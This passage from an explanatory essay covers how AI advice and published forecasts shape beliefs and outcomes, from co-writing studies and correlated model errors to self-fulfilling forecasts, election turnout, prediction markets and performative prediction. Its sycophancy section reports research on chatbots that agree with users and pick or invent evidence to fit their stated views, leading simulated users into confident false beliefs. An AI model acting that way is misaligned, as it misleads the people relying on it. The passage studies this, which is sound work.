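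A model can also influence the views of people who did not ask it for advice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text either for or against social media. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards. The survey came right after the writing task, so the study does not show how long the change in the writers' answers lasted.

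*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions and interviews with 19 participants to examine how AI suggestions influence writers. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the work, and writers did less thinking up and phrasing of their own ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the AI's influence. Editing lets a writer control her sentences, but if she thinks mainly about the suggestions, they have already narrowed what she considers.

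*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls the more general habit "belief offloading", which it defines as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. On this account, a user who first meets an opinion in a model's output may come to hold it "independently", as part of her wider set of beliefs, and switching off the assistant will not then remove it. The paper offers a definition and a set of conditions but does not show how often this happens.

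### Agreement counted as evidence

People who chat with a model often tell it what they think, and many models tend to agree with them. Researchers call this "sycophancy". It arises partly because developers train models on users' ratings, and users give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

Sycophancy creates a feedback loop within a conversation. A user states a belief, the model agrees, and she counts its agreement as new evidence. She then states the belief more firmly, and the model agrees again. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1, and treats each agreement as twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Each agreement then doubles her odds, so three agreements raise her probability to 0.67, 0.80 and then 0.89. If the model would have agreed with anything, its agreement was equally likely whether she was right or wrong, and her probability should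 still be 0.50.

Most models fall somewhere between always answering honestly and always agreeing. Suppose a model agrees automatically in 60% of its replies and answers honestly in the rest, where it supports two thirds of true claims and one third of false ones. Overall, it agrees with 87% of true claims and 73% of false ones, so each agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.18. Three agreements would justify raising a user's belief in a claim from 0.5 to 0.62, assuming each honest answer draws on fresh evidence. The model disagrees only when it answers honestly, so its disagreement is as informative as a fully honest model's, and a single "no" should halve the user's odds that the claim is true.

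Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether good reasoning would protect a user from this loop. They simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly and starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current belief implies.
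2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random, while a sycophantic reply picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
4. The user updates her belief as if the reply were impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a user reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for the false claim than for the true one. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion,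 misled fewer users at every level, so the harm came from the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies as well as from the false evidence.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. If a user leans toward the false claim, an impartial reply supports her 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true evidence can support her whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence favours her side, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Most of the evidence she hears then supports the false claim, even though all of it is true.

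Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. She fared much better than a user without that knowledge, but a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one. At higher rates, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that presented only selected true evidence misled her more than one that made evidence up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

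The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe this user as an upper limit on how well people could resist the chatbot's influence, but a real person can get other evidence by reading a newspaper or asking a friend. On the other hand, a real person may update their beliefs less carefully.

Evidence about real users is less complete. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Two of these people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that the chatbot was merely agreeing with them but carried on anyway. Such cases cannot show how common the problem is or whether these people would have formed similar beliefs without a chatbot.

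Chandra and colleagues also cite studies of users' reactions to sycophancy. Some people who notice it trust the chatbot less, as the simulated user does, while others consider it valid or even welcome it. Bo and colleagues (2025) concluded that sycophantic models mislead novices who are solving problems. Cheng and colleagues (2025) concluded that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. These studies support the claim that sycophancy harms users, but they do not test the simulation's prediction that confidence in a false belief will grow from round to round.

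### When a model's advice corrects a belief

The persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured can also make beliefs more accurate. They cite earlier work in which chatbots persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and other work in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt them. Whether beliefs become more or less accurate depends on what the model argues for and whether its claims are true. In their own experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones. A reader may still gain from an imperfect model if it replaces a worse source, such as a misleading political advertisement.

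Advice also helps more when it contains information the reader lacks. The forecasters in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment probably knew little about Bitcoin's computing power or traffic across the Mediterranean, so even a model's rough estimates could add much to what they knew. The radiologists described earlier had already studied the X-ray the model used, and on average they gained nothing from its prediction.

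In the age-guessing experiment, people who had been almost sure that someone was under 21 became much less sure when the AI disagreed. A sycophantic model seldom corrects users this way once they have stated their view. If users ask for the model's forecast before giving their own, it has no opinion of theirs to echo, although none of these studies tested how much that helps.

### Many readers, one model

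A model that improves each reader's forecast can still make a group of readers less useful. Averaging many forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel out, and errors that come from the same model do not. If *n* people make errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

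If 100 people make forecasts with independent errors and a standard deviation of 10 points, their average is typically off by 1 point. If the errors instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by about 5.5 points, and adding another million people would barely reduce that.

Consulting different models may not provide much independence. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none was more accurate than the betting market. Any competent forecasters will agree about most favourites, so this agreement does not by itself show that the models make the same errors. But someone who gets the same answer from a second model should not treat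 it as an independent opinion.

Schoenegger and colleagues expected their language-model assistants to make people's forecasts more alike and the group's combined forecast less accurate. Their data did not consistently support this, though six questions is a small sample for testing it. People may also end up with different forecasts if they chat with the same model in different ways.

Groups can gain accuracy by combining forecasters who make different mistakes. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who duplicates the others. Discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. But variety does not make up for poor forecasts. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals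 by about 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes work by Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and language models outperformed groups of either alone. The models were more accurate individually, but the people added variety. The benefit of including people would shrink if they asked a chatbot before answering, because their errors would then start to resemble the models'.

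## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

When thousands of people read the same forecast, their reactions can determine whether it comes true. In Robert Merton's 1948 example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Like any bank, it has lent out most of its customers' money and can't get it back quickly. Customers who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash and fails. Merton noted that the person who started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that he was right all along, even though the rumour was false when it started.

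A traffic forecast can be self-defeating. If a navigation service predicts a jam on the ring road at eight o'clock, some drivers who trust the forecast leave earlier and others take another route, so the road may be clear at eight.

### Why some forecast can survive publication

Let *p* be the published probability of an event, and let *R*(*p*) be its probability once people have reacted to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *R* the response function. If reactions don't affect the event, as with rain, *R* is flat. It slopes upward for the bank, because a higher published chance of failure makes failure more likely, and downward for the road.

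A published forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*. Such a forecast is a fixed point of *R*. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Simon, who studied elections, proved that a fixed point exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability the intermediate value theorem is enough. Define

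$$g(p) = R(p) - p$$

which is the amount by which the event's real probability exceeds the forecast. At *p* = 0, *g* is at least 0, because *R*(0) is a probability and can't be negative. At *p* = 1, *g* is at most 0, because *R*(1) can't exceed 1. Since *g* has no jumps, it must equal 0 somewhere between the two ends, and at that point *R*(*p*) = *p*.

The theorem shows that if *R* is continuous, some forecast accounts exactly for people's reaction to it, however strong that reaction is. Morgenstern's conclusion that an authoritative economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself therefore does not follow from the fact that people act on it. The theorem also answers Buck's worry about endless corrections to the wheat forecast, because a forecast at a fixed point needs no further correction.

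But the theorem doesn't fully answer Morgenstern's pessimism. It proves that a correct forecast exists without showing how to find it, and forecasters rarely know *R*. Several forecasts may also be correct, with very different consequences.

### Finding the fixed point by republishing

A forecaster who doesn't know *R* could publish a probability, see how often the event then happens, publish that frequency instead, and repeat. She needs many similar cases to do this, such as the same road on many mornings, because she can't measure a frequency from a single event.

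Suppose the response function for a group of similar banks is *R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*. Setting *p* = 0.3 + 0.6*p* gives a fixed point of 0.75. For the road, suppose the probability of a jam is *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which has a fixed point of 0.50. The table shows what happens if the forecaster starts at 0.50 for the banks and 0.80 for the road.

| Forecast | Banks | Road |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 |
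| Second | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.608 |
| Fourth | 0.696 | 0.435 |
| Fifth | 0.718 | 0.539 |
| Eventually | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each forecast of bank failures turns out slightly too low, and each correction makes more banks fail. The road forecasts alternate between too high and too low. In both cases the distance to the fixed point shrinks by 40% with each correction, because the slope of *R* is 0.6 for the banks and −0.6 for the road.

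Repeatedly publishing the observed frequency as the next forecast doesn't always lead to a fixed point, where the forecast matches the frequency. If *R*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 0.80 leads to a frequency of 0.20, and a forecast of 0.20 leads back to 0.80, so the forecaster never reaches the fixed point at 0.50. She would reach it if she moved each forecast only halfway to the observed frequency. When *R* is a straight line, republishing the full observed frequency converges from every starting point only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

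### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Depositors may ignore small risks and panic at large ones, which would make *R* S-shaped: fairly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One such function is

$$R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

When a published forecast affects whether a bank fails, more than one forecast can be correct. In one such case, the announced probability of failure equals the resulting probability at three fixed points, about 15%, 50% and 85%. A forecaster who announces 15% or 85% would be correct either way, although the bank is more than five times as likely to fail if the forecast is 85%.

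Republishing moves the forecast to one of the outer points. A forecast that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.15, and one that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.85, so a small difference in the first forecast can determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

Scoring the forecasts isn't enough to decide which one to publish. A correct forecast *p* has an expected squared loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for the middle forecast and 0.125 for each of the outer two. The outer two therefore score the same, even though the bank usually survives under one and usually fails under the other. Choosing between them requires a view about which outcome is better, and someone has to have the authority to make that choice.

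### When the response jumps

Continuity is a reasonable assumption when a large crowd reacts to a prediction, because each driver or depositor responds at a different threshold and the total response changes gradually. It is less reasonable when one institution acts on a cut-off, because its response can change abruptly.

Of the invented Wisconsin pupils described earlier, 74% graduate without help and 79% with it. If the school helps only pupils whose forecast is below 78.5%, no forecast can be correct. When the forecast is below 78.5%, the school helps and 79% graduate, but when it is 78.5% or more, the school doesn't help and 74% graduate.

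The forecaster can still be right on average if she varies her forecasts. She could randomly give nine in ten pupils a forecast of 78.4% and the rest 78.6%. In the first group, which gets help, 79% graduate, compared with 74% in the second, which does not. Overall, 78.5% graduate, almost exactly what she predicted. Anyone who treats 78.4% and 78.6% as the same forecast will therefore judge her forecasts accurate.

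### Perdomo's guarantee

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, turns this trick into a general method. His result is that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, whether or not *R* jumps and without knowing *R* in advance. "Accurately" has a technical meaning here. Let *x* be the known facts about a case, *p* the forecast, and *y* the outcome after people have reacted. The forecasts are accurate if

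$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\right]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every test *c* in a chosen collection, where ε is a small permitted error. A test gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. If the weight is always 1, the test checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is how Perdomo reads the 1954 guarantee. If the weight is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, it checks the forecasts for girls. Other tests can check cases with forecasts near 0.70. Researchers call forecasts that pass a whole collection of such tests "multicalibrated".

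Before each new forecast, the algorithm goes through every possible value of *p* and adds up its past errors in similar cases where its forecast was close to that value. A positive total means those forecasts were too low, and a negative total means they were too high. If the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1, it must be zero somewhere in between, by the same intermediate value theorem as in the 1954 argument, and the algorithm predicts a value where this happens. Otherwise, it predicts 0 or 1.

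The older proof required people's reactions to be continuous. The newer proof requires only that the algorithm's own running total be continuous, which the programmer can ensure by choosing a smooth measure of similarity. The algorithm's errors stay balanced even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the worst outcome for the algorithm, so they also stay balanced when ordinary people react to the forecasts. To make a single predictor, Perdomo keeps the forecasting rule from every round and picks one at random for each new case.

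The permitted error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. For 100 tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, Perdomo's formula gives a 99% chance that no test will show an error above about 0.022 after a million cases. After 10,000 cases the limit is about 0.22, which is too loose to be very useful. The protection is weaker for small groups, because a test for a group averages its error over the whole population. If the group is a tenth of the population, its forecasts can be wrong by 22 percentage points and still meet a limit of 0.022.

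The guarantee also assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome it predicts, not the recorded facts. It therefore suits forecasts of a pupil's graduation better than forecasts of a single presidential election, where there aren't many cases to learn from.

### Accurate and still undesirable

Forecasts can pass all these tests and tell people almost nothing. Perdomo's example is an event whose probability is always 1 percentage point closer to one half than the forecast would suggest, except around one half itself:

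$$R(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.50 and a number just above it is right on average and passes every smooth test. Her expected squared loss is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If she always announced 0, or always announced 1, her loss would be only 0.01. The event would happen 1% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second.

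The calibrated forecaster has kept the event as unpredictable as a coin toss, while the other two have made it either nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to consider how her forecasts influence events as well as how closely they match them. But a low loss isn't a sufficient goal either. If the event is a bank failure, announcing 0 and announcing 1 score equally well, but only announcing 0 saves the bank.

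Similarly, in the school example, the forecaster can be perfectly calibrated only if she leaves one pupil in ten without help. If she gave every pupil a forecast of 78.4%, she would be wrong by 0.6 of a percentage point, but all of them would get help.

### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct forecast if voters reacted to it. Voters might join the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the expected loser (an underdog effect). They might also stay at home because they think the result is settled.

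In the usual theory of turnout, a person votes if *P* × *B* + *D* > *C*, where *P* is her perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* the benefit if her side wins, *D* her sense of civic duty and *C* the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the race look decided lowers *P*.

Win probabilities make close races look decided. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a standard error of 2 points. Journalists used to call this a statistical dead heat, but it corresponds to an 84% chance of winning.

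In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people interpret forecasts of vote share and of the probability of winning. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared the participant's views. The forecast gave that candidate's expected vote share, her probability of winning, or both. The table shows the average answers for a candidate with a clear lead.

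| What people saw | Expected vote share | Judged chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The two forecasts describe the same race, but people who saw the win probability expected a landslide. Across all the forecasts, they were also about 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, of who would win. Some confused win probability with vote share. Of those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave almost the same figure when estimating the candidate's share of the vote.

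#### A game in which voting costs a dollar

Around 93% of people in the survey said they would vote, whatever they had seen. To test behaviour, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play five rounds of a game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Players saw their team's vote share and probability of winning, which the researchers had set at random, and could then pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

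Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the probability was 20 points from even odds, for example at 70%, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points from even. The vote share had no detectable effect, but its effect was harder to estimate because it varied only between 40% and 60%, and its coefficient (−0.13) was not much smaller than that for the probability (−0.17).

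Telling players that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no difference, although a single vote matters far more in the smaller group. They seem to have considered only whether the race was still undecided, not how likely their own vote was to decide it.

#### What the critics said

Nate Silver, whose website FiveThirtyEight popularised win probabilities, said that the experiment's results contradicted its hypothesis because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Gelman wrote that he saw no evidence for this, but the table above supports Silver, since people who read "87%" judged the chance to be about 70%. However, the same people overestimated the candidate's share of the vote by almost 10 points. The political scientist Matt Grossman suggested that turnout depends on whether the race feels like a toss-up. If so, the belief that the candidate will win by a wide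 margin could affect turnout more than the stated probability.

Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same question with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities make people's beliefs about the margin more extreme. But across four of their studies, with 854 people, he found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). Westwood and colleagues replied that stated intentions are a poor guide to behaviour, because nearly everyone says they will vote when saying so takes no effort. Gelman considered the null result too noisy to settle the question and said he didn't know whether forecasts could change the outcome of an election.

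Urminsky also argued that the effect would rarely matter, because people misread the forecast only slightly in a close race, and many voters would have to stay home to change the winner in a lopsided one. This is less reassuring when a 52% to 48% lead in the polls becomes an 84% chance of winning. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Pennsylvania by 0.7.

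#### Lower turnout need not change the winner

Suppose forecasters publish Gelman's 84%. If about 4% of the leader's voters then stay home and all of her opponent's voters turn out, her share falls from 52% to 51% and her chance of winning falls to about 69%. In the notation above, *R*(0.84) = 0.69, and the forecast is partly self-defeating. If 4% of both candidates' voters stay home, her share is still 52% and the forecast remains correct.

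In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They instead base their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Clinton on the left-leaning audiences of the websites that published win probabilities in 2016, and on the survey, in which probabilities increased people's certainty more when their own candidate was ahead. This evidence suggests that forecasts could have affected the result, but doesn't show that they did.

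Evidence from real elections is mixed and mostly concerns polls. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast, so this is probably close to the largest effect to expect. In field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those reached, but telling them by postcard did not.

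### Prediction markets

Many Americans now get election odds from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a candidate wins. Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) counts about 34,000 election markets on the two main platforms that year, up from about 2,300 in 2024, and $2.7 billion in trading on the midterms. Some news sites quote the odds in their election coverage.

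America's derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, warned in its case against Kalshi that prediction-market prices could affect fundraising, voters' preferences and turnout. According to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*, an appeals court declined to pause the ruling Kalshi had won because the regulator had too little concrete evidence. The court added that evidence that prices had confused voters about a candidate's viability could change its analysis. The regulator dropped its appeal in May 2025.

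An experiment funded by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, has since measured part of this effect. Dagens PS's *Studie*, a Swedish news report, describes how nearly 2,000 Americans who said they were registered to vote judged invented congressional candidates. Compared with a candidate whose market odds were 50%, they picked a candidate as the likely winner 10 percentage points more often when the odds were 67%, and 20 points more often when the odds were 84%. Just 19% considered such markets accurate, compared with 37% for opinion polls, and warning participants about the markets did not reduce the effect. The experiment measured who people thought would win, so it does not show that the odds changed how anyone voted or whether they voted.

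Donors and party officials may be more important readers of the odds than voters are. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that they use the odds to judge which candidates other people will support, and direct money, staff and endorsements accordingly. A candidate whose price falls could then lose the resources she needs to recover. This would make *R* slope upward, whereas complacency among the leader's supporters would make it slope downward. The paper is conceptual and contains no estimate of the size of either effect.

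A market can also do the republishing by itself. If traders know how the public will react, they buy when *R*(*p*) is above the price and sell when it is below, which pushes the price toward a fixed point. With an S-shaped response like the bank's, someone who briefly forced the price from 0.45 to 0.55 could send it toward 0.85 instead of 0.15, and the result would seem to confirm the new price. Nobody has shown that an election responds this way, but Pew Research Center notes that trading in many of the 2026 markets was thin enough for small sums to move the odds.

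## Performative prediction: models that change the data they learn from

A response function that links one forecast to one outcome can describe reactions to a single number, such as a forecast for one road or one bank. It does not cover most machine-learning models, which give each person a separate prediction. Developers change all of these predictions at once when they change the model's parameters. The function also does not cover cases where people can react in more than one way. For example, a bank's model may cause defaults by raising interest rates, and it may also lead applicants to change their payment patterns to look safer.

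In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) replaced the response function with a "distribution map", *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of people's recorded facts and outcomes that results when developers deploy a model with parameters θ.

### Two meanings of "best"

Suppose a streaming service has a model with one parameter, *t*, which sets how heavily it recommends dramas. Let *z* be a viewer's taste for dramas. Average taste is 1 when the service recommends none, and it rises as people watch more of them:

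$$z = 1 + 0.25t$$

If the differences between viewers stay the same, this equation is the distribution map. Let the service's loss be

$$\ell(t; z) = \frac{t^2}{2} - zt$$

The term *zt* is what the service gains by recommending dramas to people who like them, and *t*²/2 is what it loses by crowding out everything else, so a negative loss is a net gain.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

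$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

The parameters θ now appear in both the loss and the distribution, so "the best model" can mean two things.

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that it produces. For any average taste *z*, the service's loss is lowest at *t* = *z*. A stable model must therefore satisfy *t* = 1 + 0.25*t*, which gives *t* = 4/3.

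A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, when each is judged on the data that results from deploying it. To find this model, the service has to include the viewers' reaction in the loss before minimising it. The performative risk is then *t*²/2 − (1 + 0.25*t*)*t* = *t*²/4 − *t*, which is lowest at *t* = 2, where it is −1, compared with −8/9 for the stable model.

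The optimal model is not stable. When *t* is 2, average taste is only 1.5, so an engineer who retrained the model on the new data would lower *t* to 1.5 and lose some of the profit.

An optimal model is also much harder to recognise than a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data collected after its deployment and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, she would have to know how well every other model would perform on data that don't yet exist.

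### Retraining until nothing changes

If the service starts at *t* = 0, it observes an average taste of 1 and retrains to *t* = 1. Average taste then rises to 1.25, so the next model has *t* = 1.25, and the one after that has *t* = 1.3125. The values approach the stable model at *t* = 4/3, even if nobody at the service knows that viewers are reacting.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining always settles in this way under three conditions:

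- **Limited sensitivity.** Changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data distribution by at most ε. The proof measures this movement by the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the shortest average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. In the example, everyone's taste rises by 0.25 when *t* rises by 1, so ε is 0.25.
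- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upward in the parameters with a curvature of at least γ, so its slope gets steadily steeper away from the best model. In the example, γ is 1.
- **Smoothness.** Changing a case by a distance of 1 changes the slope of the loss by at most β. The 2020 proof also limits how fast the slope changes with the parameters. The slope in the example is *t* − *z*, so β is 1.

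If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After *k* rounds, the remaining distance satisfies

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|$$

where θ with the subscript PS is the stable model. In the example, the distance shrinks by three quarters each time, from 1.333 to 0.333 and then 0.083.

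The proof compares two deployed models whose parameters are a distance *d* apart, and asks how far apart they will be after each is retrained on its own data:

1. Because of limited sensitivity, the two models produce data distributions at most ε*d* apart.
2. The retrained version of the second model sits where the average loss on the second model's data has a slope of zero. Because of smoothness, the slope at that same point on the first model's data is at most βε*d*.
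3. Because of strong convexity, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. A point with a slope of at most βε*d* is therefore at most βε*d*/γ from the minimum on the first model's data, which is the retrained version of the first model.
4. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, every starting point leads to the same model.

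Mathematicians call such a process a contraction. Unlike the fixed-point theorem of 1954, it gives a way to reach the fixed point.

#### Dropping a condition

If viewers in the example reacted more strongly, with *z* = 1 + 1.2*t*, retraining from 0 would give 1, 2.2, 3.64 and ever larger values. A stable model exists at *t* = −5, but retraining moves away from it.

Retraining can also fail if a small change in the model makes the data distribution jump. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared error. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The optimal model still exists and predicts one half, with a loss of 0.25.

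The least obvious condition is strong convexity. Suppose the loss is the outcome multiplied by θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome is εθ. If the current θ is positive, the outcomes are positive and retraining gives θ = −1. The outcomes then become negative, and retraining gives θ = 1. The model keeps alternating between the two for any positive ε, however small, because a loss without curvature lets a tiny change in the data move the best model from one end of the range to the other. The paper also states that retraining can fail when the loss is strongly convex but not smooth.

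Developers choose the loss, so they can calculate β and γ. They can also increase γ by adding a penalty for large parameters, though this changes the model that retraining converges to. The sensitivity ε depends on how people respond to the model, so developers have to estimate it.

#### Retraining in practice

The theorem assumes that developers see the whole distribution before each retraining. In practice they see only samples, and have to decide how many to collect before they publish an update. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two strategies. In "greedy" deployment, developers publish an updated model after every new case, which works well when people react weakly to the predictions. In "lazy" deployment, they collect more and more data between releases. This takes fewer releases but more data, and reaches the stable model faster when people react strongly.

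Most developers also keep their old data, as Wisconsin's education department did with its five cohorts. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining on data from both earlier deployments and the latest one can reach a stable model in a wider range of problems than using the latest data alone. Retraining on the combined data was also faster in their tests.

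Neural networks usually fail the convexity condition, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore treats the data distribution as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is a natural choice because people react to what a model predicts, but it requires a stronger assumption about how they react.

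### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model currently in use and θ a model that might replace it:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

The learning term is the new model's loss on people as they are now. The steering term is the change in that loss when people react to the new model.

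Suppose the streaming service replaces its stable model, *t* = 4/3, with the optimal one, *t* = 2. If viewers kept their current taste of 4/3, the new model's loss would be 2 − 8/3 = −2/3. This is 2/9 higher than the stable model's loss of −8/9, because the new model fits current viewers less well. But the new model also raises average taste to 1.5, which lowers the loss by 1/3, to −1. The overall loss falls by 1/9 because the gain from changing viewers' taste is larger than the loss from the worse fit.

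The loss function makes this worthwhile. It can also be written as

$$\frac{t^2}{2} - zt = \frac{(t - z)^2}{2} - \frac{z^2}{2}$$

which is half the squared error minus half of *z*². The service can lower its loss by predicting taste more accurately or by making viewers like dramas more.

| Model | Average taste | Half the squared error | Half of taste squared | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 1.25 | 0.031 | 0.781 | −0.750 |
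| *t* = 4/3 (stable) | 1.333 | 0 | 0.889 | −0.889 |
| *t* = 2 (optimal) | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | −1 |

If the service minimised only the squared error, the stable and optimal models would both be at 4/3, and it would have no reason to push tastes further. Repeated retraining also leaves out the steering term, but it still raises average taste from 1 to 4/3. A service can therefore change viewers' tastes without having a motive to steer them.

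Ordinary squared error can also reward steering when the outcome is yes or no. The 2020 paper shows this with a biased coin, and the following numbers are one version of that example. Suppose an event happens to 70% of one group and 30% of another when a model gives everyone a 50% chance of it. Each percentage point a prediction moves away from 50% moves the real chance 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the real rates exactly, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, while the real rates are only 77% and 23%. Its expected squared error is still lower, at 0.1833, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes less uncertain.

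The two examples are mathematically the same problem. If *t* and *z* are measured as distances from 50%, the expected squared error for a yes-or-no event is the same as the streaming service's loss, apart from a constant and a factor of two. Steering is therefore not limited to companies that profit from a particular taste.

### Finding the optimal model

The 2020 paper proves that stable and optimal models can't be far apart if people react weakly and the loss is strongly convex. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most the loss can change when a case changes by 1. If the service can set *t* anywhere between 0 and 2, *L* is 2 and the limit is 1, while the actual distance is two thirds.

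The guarantee is of little use when people react strongly. Suppose average taste is 1 + 0.6*t*. Retraining still converges because 0.6 is less than γ/β = 1, and it settles at *t* = 2.5. But the performative risk is now −0.1*t*² − *t*, which keeps falling as *t* rises, so a service that minimised it would recommend as many dramas as it could. If the highest possible value of *t* is 10, the formula gives a maximum distance of 12, which is more than the range of *t*.

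A developer who wants the optimal model has to learn how people react to models she hasn't yet deployed. She can make small changes to her model and keep those that lower the loss, but if the performative risk has several low points, she may get stuck at one that isn't the lowest.

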